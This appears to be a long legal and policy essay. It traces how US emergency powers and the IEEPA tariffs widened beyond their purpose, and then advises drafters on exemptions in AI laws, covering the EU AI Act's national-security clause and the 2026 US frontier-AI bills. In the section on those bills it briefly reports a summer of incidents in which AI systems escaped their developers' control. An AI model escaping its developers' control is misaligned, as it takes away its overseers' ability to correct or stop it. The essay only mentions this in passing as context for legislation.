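The yearly time limit survived *Chadha*, but a president can renew an emergency with a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Donald Trump renewed the emergency that Bush had declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The stated reason was that "the terrorist threat continues". Every president since Bush has renewed it. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* suggests that the Act's drafters did not expect presidents to renew each other's emergencies every year.

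The time limit has had some effect. An emergency over Russian uranium expired in June 2013 because President Barack Obama did not renew it, though he had declared a replacement with the same practical effect a year earlier. One of the emergencies over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018, because Obama had renewed it in January 2017, two months before it was due, and Trump did not renew it again until March 2018. The 2009 swine flu emergency has no recorded renewal or termination, so it presumably lapsed too. Automatic expiry can therefore end an emergency that a president has forgotten or no longer wants, but not one he wants to keep, because he decides whether to renew it.

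An emergency can be renewed after the measures it was meant to support have ended. In 2014 Obama ended the substantive provisions of a 2003 order protecting Iraqi funds but left the emergency in place. Trump renewed it in May 2026.

Congress mostly ignored the six-monthly reviews. The first Iranian emergency alone should have led to 78 of them between November 1979 and early 2019. In a guide published shortly before the votes on the border emergency, the Brennan Center reported that Congress had not voted to end an emergency in more than 40 years. Missing a review has no legal consequence, and the emergency continues. Members also had little to gain from forcing a vote on a resolution that the president could veto, especially if doing so made them appear to side with a hostile government.

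The reviews might have mattered more if an emergency ended whenever Congress failed to review it. Under the Act, both routine checks favour continuing an emergency, because the president, who usually wants to keep the powers, has to do very little to renew them, while Congress has to do a great deal to take them away.

### The border emergency of 2019

In February 2019 Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall that Congress had repeatedly refused to fund. Unlawful crossings were close to a 40-year low, and Trump himself said, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster."

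The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Good Authority, a political science website, reports that 12 Republican senators joined the majority. These votes would have ended the emergency under the 1976 rule, but the 1985 rule allowed Trump to veto the resolution, and he did. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each house.

| | Votes to end it | Votes to keep it | Needed under the 1976 rule | Needed to override a veto | Votes short of an override |
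|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 245 | 182 | 214 | 285 | 40 |
| Senate | 59 | 41 | 51 | 67 | 8 |

Under the 1976 rule, the president could keep an emergency going only if at least half the members voting in one chamber supported him, which meant 50 senators if everyone voted. He now needs just over a third of those voting in one chamber, which means 34 senators if everyone votes, or 143 representatives at the House's 2019 turnout.

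Some members may have voted to end the emergency because they knew Trump would veto the resolution, so a binding vote might have produced smaller majorities. But under the 1976 rule, nine senators or 32 representatives would have had to change sides to save the emergency, so the emergency would probably have ended. Congress passed a second resolution later in 2019, and Trump vetoed it too.

Congress voted twice to end the border emergency, but it stayed in force until President Joe Biden ended it on his first day in office in January 2021. Trump reinstated it on his first day back in January 2025.

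Congress has ended only one emergency, the one over COVID-19. It passed a joint resolution in 2023, three years into the emergency, and Biden signed it. In 2025, according to Deeks and Eichensehr, the Senate voted to end an emergency that Trump had used to impose tariffs on Canada, but the House did not vote on the resolution.

Presidents of both parties have an incentive to stretch emergency powers. Biden also used an emergency to get around Congress when he tried to cancel student debt in 2022, after Congress had failed to act on it. He relied on a statute that lets the government "waive or modify" student aid rules in an emergency. The Supreme Court ruled that the statute allowed smaller changes to repayment terms, not the cancellation of $430 billion.

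The 2019 votes led to a serious attempt at reform. Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced the ARTICLE ONE Act, which would have ended an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and required Congress to renew that approval every year. All the Democrats on a Republican-led Senate committee supported the bill, but it did not become law. The House passed its own limits in December 2021, but they did not become law either. Somin (2026) was still calling for reform that November in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, and he accused presidents of trying to turn emergency powers into "blank checks".

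### How many emergencies are in force

The Brennan Center's list gives no total for the emergencies in force, but counting its entries gives 47 that a president had declared or renewed in the year before 24 June 2026. Ten more had no termination or current renewal on record, and most of those have probably lapsed. The Preamble gives a total of at least 48.

Trump has since declared another emergency, in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), published on 26 August. The emergency he declared over the same electricity network in May 2020 is one of the ten with no recorded end.

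The oldest emergency still in force is the one Carter declared over Iran on 14 November 1979. It was 46 years old when the list closed, older than the banking emergency was when it alarmed the Senate in 1973.

Presidents are also declaring emergencies more often. A New York Times analysis carried in The Spokesman-Review found an average of about seven declarations per four-year term between January 1981 and January 2025. Biden made 11 in his four years. Trump made nine in the first eight months of his second term, on matters including energy production, illegal drugs and the trade deficit.

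However, most of the available powers have never been used. Near the end of Trump's first term, more than 40 years after the Act passed, Goitein wrote in Good Authority that nearly 70 percent had never been used. She counted 123 provisions at the time and 137 in her later work. The unused share may have fallen since Trump returned to office.

### Sanctions and restraint

Most of these emergencies have little in common with the border wall. According to the House committee's memo, 65 of the 71 declarations made by mid-2021 relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president block property and transactions in response to a foreign threat. Presidents use it mainly for sanctions. The law requires an emergency declaration every year to freeze the assets of a warlord or a drug trafficker, even if nobody in Washington regards the situation as a crisis.

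Congress largely accepts this. Lee's bill left out emergencies that rested solely on IEEPA, though it would have banned the use of IEEPA for tariffs. Goitein attributes the omission to Congress not wanting to become responsible for the more than 30 sanctions programmes the law supported. She also writes that presidents have treated IEEPA as a general power to impose sanctions since it passed. The large number of emergencies therefore mainly reflects heavy use of a power that Congress is content for presidents to have, rather than a widening of that power.

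Export controls are a clear case of toleration. The export control statute had an end date, and Congress repeatedly failed to renew it in time. From 1983 onward, presidents responded by declaring emergencies to keep the export rules in force. The emergency that Bush declared in August 2001 was still in effect when Trump renewed it in August 2025.

Tolerating poorly justified emergencies has nevertheless weakened the law's requirements in practice. IEEPA requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. When Obama declared such an emergency over Venezuela in 2015, a senior aide said the United States did not believe Venezuela threatened its national security. The required finding had become a formality, so a later president who declared an emergency on weak grounds could point to a long practice of doing so.

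It is also hard to tell how often Congress left an emergency in place because it approved. Before 1983, a majority could end an emergency, but since then it has usually been unable to end one that the president wants to keep, so members who objected have had little reason to spend time on it.

Presidents nevertheless showed restraint. Outside the sanctions programmes, they declared only a handful of emergencies between 1976 and 2019, mostly after sudden events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. Even Goitein, one of the system's strongest critics, finds surprisingly little abuse in those decades. No president has used an emergency to shut down the country's communications. Weak safeguards therefore do not automatically lead to abuse. Between *Chadha* and the border wall, 36 years passed, and for most of that time the main limit on the powers was the president's own judgment.

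### Tariffs under a sanctions law

The limits of relying on that judgment became clear in 2025. Early in the year Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China, and then over the trade deficit. He used IEEPA to impose tariffs in response, starting at 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican imports and 10 percent on most Chinese ones. In April he added a tariff of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. Within about a week he raised the new rate on Chinese goods from 34 percent to 84 and then to 125, bringing the total on most of them to 145 percent.

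IEEPA does not mention tariffs. It lists nine things a president may do with foreign property and trade, including "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", and the government based its tariffs on the power to "regulate" importation. Presidents had used that power for sanctions, and this reinterpretation widened it to cover taxes on goods from almost every country.

The government's argument had some precedent. In 1971 Nixon imposed a temporary import surcharge of 10 percent, which his administration later defended in court under the Trading with the Enemy Act, an older wartime law that also let presidents regulate imports. A specialised appeals court accepted that defence in 1975 but limited its ruling to the case at hand. Two years later Congress copied the wording into IEEPA without stating whether it covered tariffs. As with the punishment clause, reusing familiar wording left its meaning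 open to later dispute.

Small businesses and 12 states sued. The lower courts ruled against the tariffs, although four judges of the federal appeals court would have upheld them. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise any tariffs.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that a tariff is a tax and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. When Congress lets a president set tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and attaches limits. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. IEEPA applies "regulate" to exports as well as imports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

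The best argument for the tariffs was that a president who may ban an import can also take the milder step of taxing it. The majority replied that a tax is a different kind of power because it raises revenue from Americans. This answer is persuasive if the aim is to keep Congress in control of public money. It is less obvious to an importer, who would usually prefer a tax to a ban.

The six justices disagreed on how to read emergency laws in general. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for actions of great economic or political importance. They refused to exempt emergencies from this doctrine, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary interpretation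 was enough to decide the case. A drafter therefore cannot assume courts will always read a vague emergency power narrowly.

Earlier presidents' restraint helped the challengers. The Court noted that no president before Trump had read IEEPA as allowing him to impose tariffs, and it treated this as evidence of what the statute meant. With convict leasing, by contrast, the long absence of a challenge had helped the broad reading of the Thirteenth Amendment's exception for punishment.

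The ruling came a year after the first tariff orders. By then, the government had collected more than $130 billion, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Within hours of the ruling, the government imposed replacement tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which caps them at 15 percent and 150 days. Because the statute spells out those limits, a president who wants to exceed them has much less room to argue about what Congress meant.

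The Court ruled on which powers an emergency declaration gives the president. It did not decide whether a long-standing trade deficit is an emergency, a question the government had argued no court could review. Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency on 24 March 2026, a month after losing the case. The declaration can still support measures that IEEPA allows, such as restrictions on transactions.

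### Evidence from other democracies

Most of the criticism of the American system comes from people who want to change it. Somin was one of the lawyers for the businesses in the tariff case, and Goitein helped write the Brennan Center's brief against the tariffs. Their facts are largely on the public record, but evidence from other countries is a useful check on the claim that emergency powers do lasting damage.

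Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that their democratic institutions were 75 percent more likely to decline during a state of emergency than at other times. Part of this difference may come from the crises themselves, since a war or an economic collapse can weaken a democracy whether or not anyone declares an emergency. Leaders who already intend to weaken their opponents may also be more willing to declare an emergency.

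The study measured democratic decline, so it is only indirect evidence about whether emergency powers outlast the events that justified them. It also applies more closely to countries whose constitutions let a leader suspend rights during an emergency. An American declaration does not override constitutional rights, and a routine freeze on a foreign official's bank account is unlikely to weaken American democracy. The finding is more relevant to emergencies like the one over the border wall, which a president declared to overrule Congress.

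## Deciding whether to grant an exemption

In 1864, the Senate accepted the Thirteenth Amendment's punishment clause with hardly any debate about whether the amendment needed it. When asked to exempt something from an AI law, a drafter can refuse, exclude it from the law's scope, lift only the duties that cause the difficulty, or drop the provision that prompted the request.

Suppose a bill bans face recognition in public places and requires safety tests for all high-risk AI, and the interior ministry objects to the ban on behalf of the police. If the drafter refuses an exemption, the ban stays intact, but the ministry may turn its allies against the bill. A scope exclusion for policing would also free the police from the safety tests, which the ministry never objected to. Partial relief could let the police search a crowd for a kidnapped child with a judge's permission and leave every other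 duty in place. Dropping the ban would let shops and football grounds use face recognition as well as the police, but police systems would still need safety tests, and there would be no exemption to widen.

Dropping a provision makes most sense when it mainly concerns the people asking for an exemption. A ban on public face recognition, for example, has little effect if it exempts the police. A provision can also be dropped with little notice. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which protected employees who report dangers. In July they turned its core into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which left those protections out, though nobody has shown that a company asked for the cut. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the group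 Canary, calls the omission odd because the bill lets any employee report a safety incident confidentially but does not stop the employer from firing them.

### The case for granting

Sponsors usually defend an exemption by arguing that a law with a gap is better than no law. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, called the bill "not perfect" at its introduction but said Congress needed one that "can actually pass" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If opponents have the votes to block a bill, refusing the exemption protects nobody, because the bill fails and its duties bind no one.

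The alternative to a bill is existing law, though, and there is usually some. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI (the most advanced general models), but he thought it would do more harm than good as written because of the state laws it would displace.

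Sometimes a legislature lacks the power to impose the duty. Refusing an exemption then creates no enforceable duty and gives opponents a reason to challenge the law in court. During the EU negotiations, governments argued that the EU lacked this power over national security. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* replied that the Act sets basic requirements for products in a single market, such as accuracy and resistance to attack, and does not regulate how states protect themselves. A drafter who accepts the governments' argument still has to work out where the legislature's power stops and exempt only what lies beyond it.

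Secrecy is a good reason to lift a duty to publish, but a much weaker reason to lift the duty to test. Security agencies can fairly object that a regulator's files can leak, and that an office holding reports on every classified system would be an obvious target for spies. That is a reason to use inspectors with security clearance and keep fewer copies of the reports.

### The case for refusing

An exemption creates people who will defend it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each lose a little. Convict leasing fits his argument well, with lessees and fee-paid sheriffs on one side and prisoners on the other. A contractor whose AI product is exempt saves the cost of compliance on every sale, while someone the product wrongly flags as a threat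 may never learn that the product exists.

Legislative procedure helps beneficiaries keep an exemption. In the EU, repealing one normally takes a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority of national governments. Governments with enough votes to extract an exemption therefore have enough to keep it. In the United States, a president who likes an exemption can veto its repeal, just as he can veto a resolution ending an emergency.

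One exemption also makes the next harder to refuse. South Korea's science ministry cited the EU's security exemption alongside its own. Within a country, once one agency is exempt, another can ask why it must still follow the rules.

Some opponents of compromise worry more about timing. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that passing such a weak bill could forestall stronger regulation later. This is a forecast, and legislatures sometimes strengthen weak laws. The EU's experience gives the forecast some support, because proposals to change the AI Act soon after it passed included delays and lighter duties.

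The argument about beneficiaries has better historical evidence than the others. It is strongest against exemptions that save or earn somebody money, and much weaker against exemptions for groups such as a university laboratory that sells nothing.

### What governments and researchers asked for in the EU

Only some of the AI Act's exemptions were concessions. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 left out AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes, so no government had to bargain for that exclusion. Later that year, Slovenia circulated a compromise text as chair of the Council, where national governments vote on EU laws. According to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, this text added national security to the military exclusion and inserted two exclusions for research.

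The Center and seven other organisations opposed a blanket exclusion for national security and wanted governments to justify each exemption as strictly necessary and proportionate. They argued that developers would not distinguish between a system for investigating a drug gang and one for investigating a bomb threat. Their example was the phone spyware Pegasus. Its maker, NSO Group, nominally supplied it for national security, but police forces allegedly used it too. The governments kept the exclusion.

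The bargaining over police use came later and is better documented. Investigate Europe, a team of journalists, analysed more than 100 documents, including some from meetings of the committee of ambassadors that prepares the Council's decisions. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* summarises their findings. France led a campaign to let police and border agencies avoid the ban on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits) in public spaces. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria expressed support. France and others also wanted police and immigration authorities to be free to use emotion recognition. Greece wanted real-time biometric analysis of citizens, refugees and asylum seekers in public places.

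The governments got much of this. The campaign group The Good Lobby (2025) adds that the exemptions cover private companies that supply the police, and that a late change lets companies certify their own products as not high-risk. It warns that police could put a political protest under AI surveillance by citing national security. The Act's Recital 24 places law-enforcement uses under the Act, but a police force might still avoid the Act by claiming national security if nobody checks the claim.

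Experts disagree about how much the concessions matter. The Dutch digital-rights lawyer Anton Ekker expects them to have little effect in practice. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel points out that oversight mostly begins after a violation. Both could be right if violations are rare but hard to remedy.

Wernick and Meding (2026) say in *Position* that the Commission had not reviewed how the law would affect academic research. Researchers objected that early drafts contained no research exemption. Adding one corrected an oversight, and there is no sign that anyone offered votes in return. Wernick and Meding think the exemption is still too narrow, because a scientist who publishes a model alongside a paper may lose it, but they accept that a generous exemption would give companies a way around the law.

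### Would the AI Act have failed without them?

It would not have failed over research, and the military exclusion was never in dispute. The security and police exemptions are harder to judge.

A group of at least four governments can block an EU law if they represent more than 35 percent of the EU's population. France and the eight supporters named above represent roughly 43 percent, so they could have stopped the Act. They needed both France and Italy, because losing either one would have left the rest well below 35 percent. A sponsor able to satisfy Italy separately might have had to concede much less to France.

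Governments that could have blocked the Act may not have been willing to. The documents, as reported, show what governments asked for, but not what they would have voted down. A government that blocked the Act over police cameras would also have lost common rules for its own AI companies, which could then have faced a different law in each country. In February 2024 the ambassadors approved the final text unanimously, with far more support than it needed. But unanimity is weak evidence that the Act had votes to spare, because governments often join a majority once they know the result.

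The Act probably did need some exemption for national security, since governments are protective of their power in that area and had a serious legal argument. It probably could have passed with narrower exceptions for the police, especially on emotion recognition, which seems too minor a reason to block a whole law. These judgments are uncertain even in hindsight, and sponsors know less during a negotiation, so they should ask a government that demands an exemption which part of the bill it would vote against, and why.

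### Famous failures are a biased sample

Convict leasing and American emergency powers are well known because they went wrong. Exemptions that stay within their limits cause no scandal, and historians rarely write about them. Studying notorious cases can therefore show how exemptions widen, but not how often. To measure that, you would have to list every exemption a legislature granted in, say, 1990 and track what happened to each.

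The sample is also misleading in the other direction, because a secret exemption can widen without outsiders noticing, and some that seem quiet may not be narrow. Even notorious laws contain exemptions that nobody abuses, such as the many emergency powers that American presidents have left unused.

American patent law has an exemption that stayed narrow. In 1813 Justice Joseph Story wrote in *Whittemore v. Cutter* that Congress could not have meant to punish someone who built a patented machine merely for "philosophical experiments", by which he meant scientific ones. This became the experimental-use defence, which universities later assumed covered them. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), however, a federal appeals court held that even a non-profit university's research can fall outside the defence. The court reasoned that research furthers the university's business of teaching students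 and attracting grants, and the defence now protects little beyond experiments done out of idle curiosity.

A related exemption, by contrast, came to cover more over time. In 1984 the same court refused to let a generic drug maker test a patented drug before the patent expired. Congress responded that year with a statutory exemption for work "reasonably related" to seeking a regulator's approval. The Supreme Court extended it to medical devices in 1990 and to early laboratory research in 2005, including some research on compounds that never reach the regulator. Whether this counts as widening is debatable, since Congress had chosen loose wording and wanted cheaper drugs.

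The nuclear example is weaker than it appears. Under the standard safeguards agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), drawn up in the early 1970s, a state without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as powering a submarine. The state must inform the agency, promise not to make weapons with the material, agree on when inspections will stop and resume, and keep the agency updated on how much material is outside inspection.

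No state used the provision in its first fifty years, surely in large part because nuclear submarines are extremely expensive and few countries want them. Canada planned a fleet in 1987 but gave it up two years later. Australia and Brazil have since opened talks with the agency about submarines, which will be the first real test of provisions like this. An AI exemption is unlikely to go unused for fifty years, because a company can claim one by changing a product description.

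| Exemption | Who first decides that it applies | Who can contest that | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment clause | State legislatures and courts | Prisoners, mostly without money or votes | Widened greatly |
| US emergency powers | The president | Congress, usually needing two-thirds of each house; businesses in court | Widened in some uses; most powers long unused |
| Experimental-use defence | The researcher | The patent holder, in court | Narrowed |
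| Drug-testing exemption | The company running the tests | The patent holder, in court | Grew through interpretation |
| Naval propulsion | The state, which must notify the IAEA | The IAEA, on timing and reporting but not on the military use | Unused for fifty years |

Five cases are too few to prove a rule, especially since the last three were included because they complicate the first two. But they suggest that it helps keep an exemption narrow if an opponent knows about each use, loses money by it and can afford a lawyer. Patent holders fit that description, unlike leased prisoners. The drug-testing exemption grew despite such opponents, so even a well-funded challenger can lose when the wording is loose.

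Like the prisoners, the people harmed by an exempt AI system will usually be unaware or unable to sue. A company's competitors are better placed to object. A firm that pays for safety tests has good reason to complain about a rival that avoids them by calling its product research, as manufacturers once complained about convict labour. Drafters can use this incentive by requiring the names of those who claim an exemption to be published and by giving competitors a right to challenge the claims.

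### Questions to settle first: the American bills of 2026

Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI before it in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes their shared structure, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations and a government power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act's exemptions are the easiest to examine, in the version introduced in July. Trahan has since revised the bill, so anyone relying on a clause from July should check that it is still there.

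A drafter should ask whether the bill would fail without the concession, and ask again as the politics change. In June the sponsors apparently thought that a federal law had to override state ones. The July bill narrowed the override to three subjects (transparency, outside audits and incident reporting) but dropped the three-year limit. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations urged the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. By December, after a summer of incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control, none of the three proposals overrode stronger state laws. None of them has passed, though, so the sponsors may yet have to offer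 the concession again.

It also matters whether the objection is to the whole law or to one duty. The July FRONTIER Act grants partial relief for secrecy. A developer that supplies a model under a security-related confidentiality agreement may postpone publishing its safety report, but only if it sends the report to the regulator by the time the model is in use. This addresses the security objection while keeping the regulator informed. However, the delay lasts until the model has a non-confidential release, and a model built for one intelligence agency may never have one.

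Drafters also need to settle who decides that an exemption applies. FRONTIER's most important exemption is easy to miss because it sits in a definition. The bill's risk assessments and emergency orders depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which excludes risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The exclusion is there for a sensible reason. Armed forces lawfully use deadly force, so without the clause many military contracts might count as catastrophic risks. But the clause covers every federal agency, requires no notice to anyone, and in practice lets the government's own lawyers judge first what is lawful. It is narrower than the EU's scope exclusion in one respect, because a developer that sells to the government must still report a loss of control over its model.

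Another clause of the bill shields the licensed organisations that check the largest developers from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm. An injured person could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might take on the work without some protection, but this immunity covers even those that do it carelessly.

Size limits exempt everyone below them, and the drafter should check that they can be lowered as well as raised. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue would have had no duties under it. The July bill removed that floor for its basic duties, which apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the bill, the regulator can raise this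 threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with less computing power, so the exempt group would grow without any decision by Congress. *Congress moves at tech pace* recommends reversing the rule so that the regulator can lower the threshold.

The same commentary discusses what would happen if a court struck down part of the bill. The July text did not make the override of state laws depend on the new federal duties. If a court had struck down the federal transparency rules, developers could have been free of both those rules and the state laws. Congress had the same problem when it lost its legislative veto over emergencies.

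The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists plans for safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. It mentions no exemptions, but the bill may still include some, since the announcement of the FRONTIER Act also left out the clause on federal activity. Representative Don Beyer, one of the sponsors, said in November that they were still seeking advice on the text. Exemptions are easiest to refuse at this stage, because nobody has come to rely on one yet.

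The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. An exemption from approval is worth more than an exemption from paperwork because it saves months as well as money, so Schiff should expect more requests for one. If "release" doesn't cover a company's use of its own model, or a sale to a federal agency, some of the most capable systems would need no approval. The July FRONTIER Act addresses the first gap by applying its risk reports and emergency orders to internal use as well.

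## Wording a military or national-security exemption

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act is a good text to study before drafting a security exemption, because South Korea has adopted a similar one and other countries may follow. In 2026 EU lawmakers amended several other parts of Article 2 but left this paragraph alone. It contains three rules:

- The Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law, and it does not affect the member states' powers over national security.
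- The Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" someone sells, supplies or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.
- The Act does not apply to AI systems that nobody has sold or supplied in the Union, if people there use the output exclusively for those purposes.

The EU AI Act's exemption for areas outside the scope of EU law adds little, since the Act could not apply there anyway. Its reach depends on where the EU's Court of Justice draws the limits of EU law. The exemption for systems used exclusively for military or national-security purposes goes further, because it applies even where the EU had the power to regulate them.

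### The wording of Article 2(3)

The word "exclusively" keeps the exemption narrow. A supplier has to meet this test when placing a system on the market (first making it available in the Union). The test also applies to putting a system into service (supplying it for first use, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose), and anyone who uses the system later has to meet it again. A company that sells video-analysis software only to an army is therefore exempt, but it has to comply with the Act if it also offers the software to football grounds.

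The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) apply the test to a company that offers remote biometric identification for both police and national-security work. The company has to comply with the Act because it sells the system for both purposes, but an intelligence agency that buys the system can still use it outside the Act. The words "in so far" allow the Act to cover the seller of a system without covering one of its users.

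In the master's thesis *Beyond the Scope*, Laag asks whether the developer or the user decides that a purpose is exclusive. The Act's definitions suggest that the provider largely decides at the time of sale, because a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documents, and that the user decides after that. A provider who wants the exemption therefore has a reason to write "national security only" in the brochure and not to ask how the customer plans to use the system later.

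The Act does not define "military", "defence" or "national security", although it does define the neighbouring category of law enforcement, which includes preventing threats to public security. Even "military" is open to argument. Software that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk under the Act, but an army that used it to choose recruits could call this a military purpose, even though a rejected recruit has the same interest in a fair assessment as any other job applicant.

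The words "regardless of the type of entity" extend the exemption to contractors. Without them, a ministry would be exempt if its own engineers did the work but not if it hired a company to do it. The same words mean that security services are not exempt merely for being security services. If an intelligence agency helps the tax office find fraud, that work falls under the Act. According to the European Commission, so do the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies.

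The Act normally covers a company outside the Union if people in the Union use what its AI system produces. Article 2(3) makes an exception when the output is used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so an American company can analyse satellite images in Virginia and send the results to a European defence ministry without coming under the Act. But the company cannot easily observe how the results are used. If the ministry passes them to the police, the company may lose its exemption without knowing it. Anyone who copies this rule should state whether the foreign supplier or the recipient is responsible when that happens.

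### When an exempt system gets a new use

The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* explains what happens when the police start using a military system, but Article 2(3) does not. A recital helps courts interpret an EU law but cannot impose duties that the articles do not contain, so a careful drafter would have put these rules in the article. The table shows how the rules work.

| Supplied for | Used for | Supplier's position | User's position |
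|---|---|---|---|
| Security only | Security | Exempt | Exempt |
| Security only | Police or civilian work | Exempt at the sale | Must make sure the system complies |
| Security and other purposes | Security | Must comply | Exempt |
| Security and other purposes | Police or civilian work | Must comply | Must comply |
| Police or civilian work only | Security | Must comply | Exempt |

The supplier of a dual-use system, one that serves both security and civilian purposes, therefore gets no exemption. This is one of the best features of the EU's wording, because it gives companies a commercial reason to comply. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou expects companies that supply both markets to need at least two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. A single compliant version would also work, and would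 usually be cheaper to maintain. Vogiatzoglou doubts that systems built purely to avoid the Act would be profitable.

The weak point is a system sold only for security and later adopted by the police. The police must then make sure it complies, and the Commission's guidelines require them to check this before they start using it. But the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems concern matters the maker controls, such as training data, risk management and technical documentation. A user who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so a police force could have to document a system it did not build. The maker may have kept no suitable records, since it did not have to, and may have no contractual duty to help.

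In that situation the police can either give up the system or use it illegally. If they use it, outsiders may never find out, because no regulator has a record of the original sale. The rule that brings the system back under the Act is clear enough, but it relies on the police to report themselves.

The Slovenian compromise text already brought military systems under the law once someone used them for another purpose, according to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022). The recital in the final Act usefully adds that this includes temporary use. Otherwise, a police force that borrowed an army's cameras for a summit weekend could have argued that the system was still military.

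### Does the exemption conflict with EU case law?

The Court of Justice decided *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net* on 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* was about the bulk communications data that British intelligence agencies obtained from telecommunications companies. The Court accepted that each state defines its own essential security interests, but held in both cases that invoking security does not free a state from EU law.

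In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court also distinguished between what a state does itself and what it makes private companies do. On Vogiatzoglou's reading, only purely governmental activity escapes EU law on national-security grounds. If a state requires a company to act for it in a field that EU law regulates, EU law applies and the Court can review the measure. Article 2(3) does not make this distinction and exempts security work "regardless of the type of entity". Vogiatzoglou concludes that the exemption arguably contradicts case law that ranks above the Act, so a future ruling could bring the Act into line with that case law. The member states had tried almost the same wording in 2021, in a proposed regulation on electronic privacy.

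The opposing argument starts from Article 4(2) of the EU Treaty, which leaves national security to the member states. A government that has to prevent attacks needs to choose its own tools and, as Vogiatzoglou acknowledges, few intelligence services can build AI systems without help from industry. If the EU could regulate everything contractors worked on, Article 4(2) would protect only states rich enough to do without them.

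In the 2020 cases, a national government tried to escape an EU law that already covered telecommunications companies. Article 2(3), by contrast, is itself part of an EU law. The judgments therefore do not mean that the EU must regulate security whenever a private company takes part. The Treaty may permit a complete exclusion even if it does not require one.

The opposing argument is probably stronger on whether the exemption is valid, but Vogiatzoglou's argument is more persuasive on how far the exemption reaches. "National security" is now a term in an EU regulation, so the Court can decide what it means, and it has long interpreted security exceptions strictly. A judge who disliked a government's use of Article 2(3) could hold that the activity was not national security, without striking down the exemption.

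Other EU laws still apply. The EU's data protection rules have their own national-security exemption, but the 2020 case law limits it to purely governmental processing. An intelligence service that uses a private company's photographs in a face-matching system may therefore be exempt from the AI Act but still subject to data protection law.

### What counts as national security

In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. Later judgments made clear that it does not include road safety or the organisation of the courts. Drafters outside the EU could borrow this definition, which leaves much less room for argument than the words "national security" alone.

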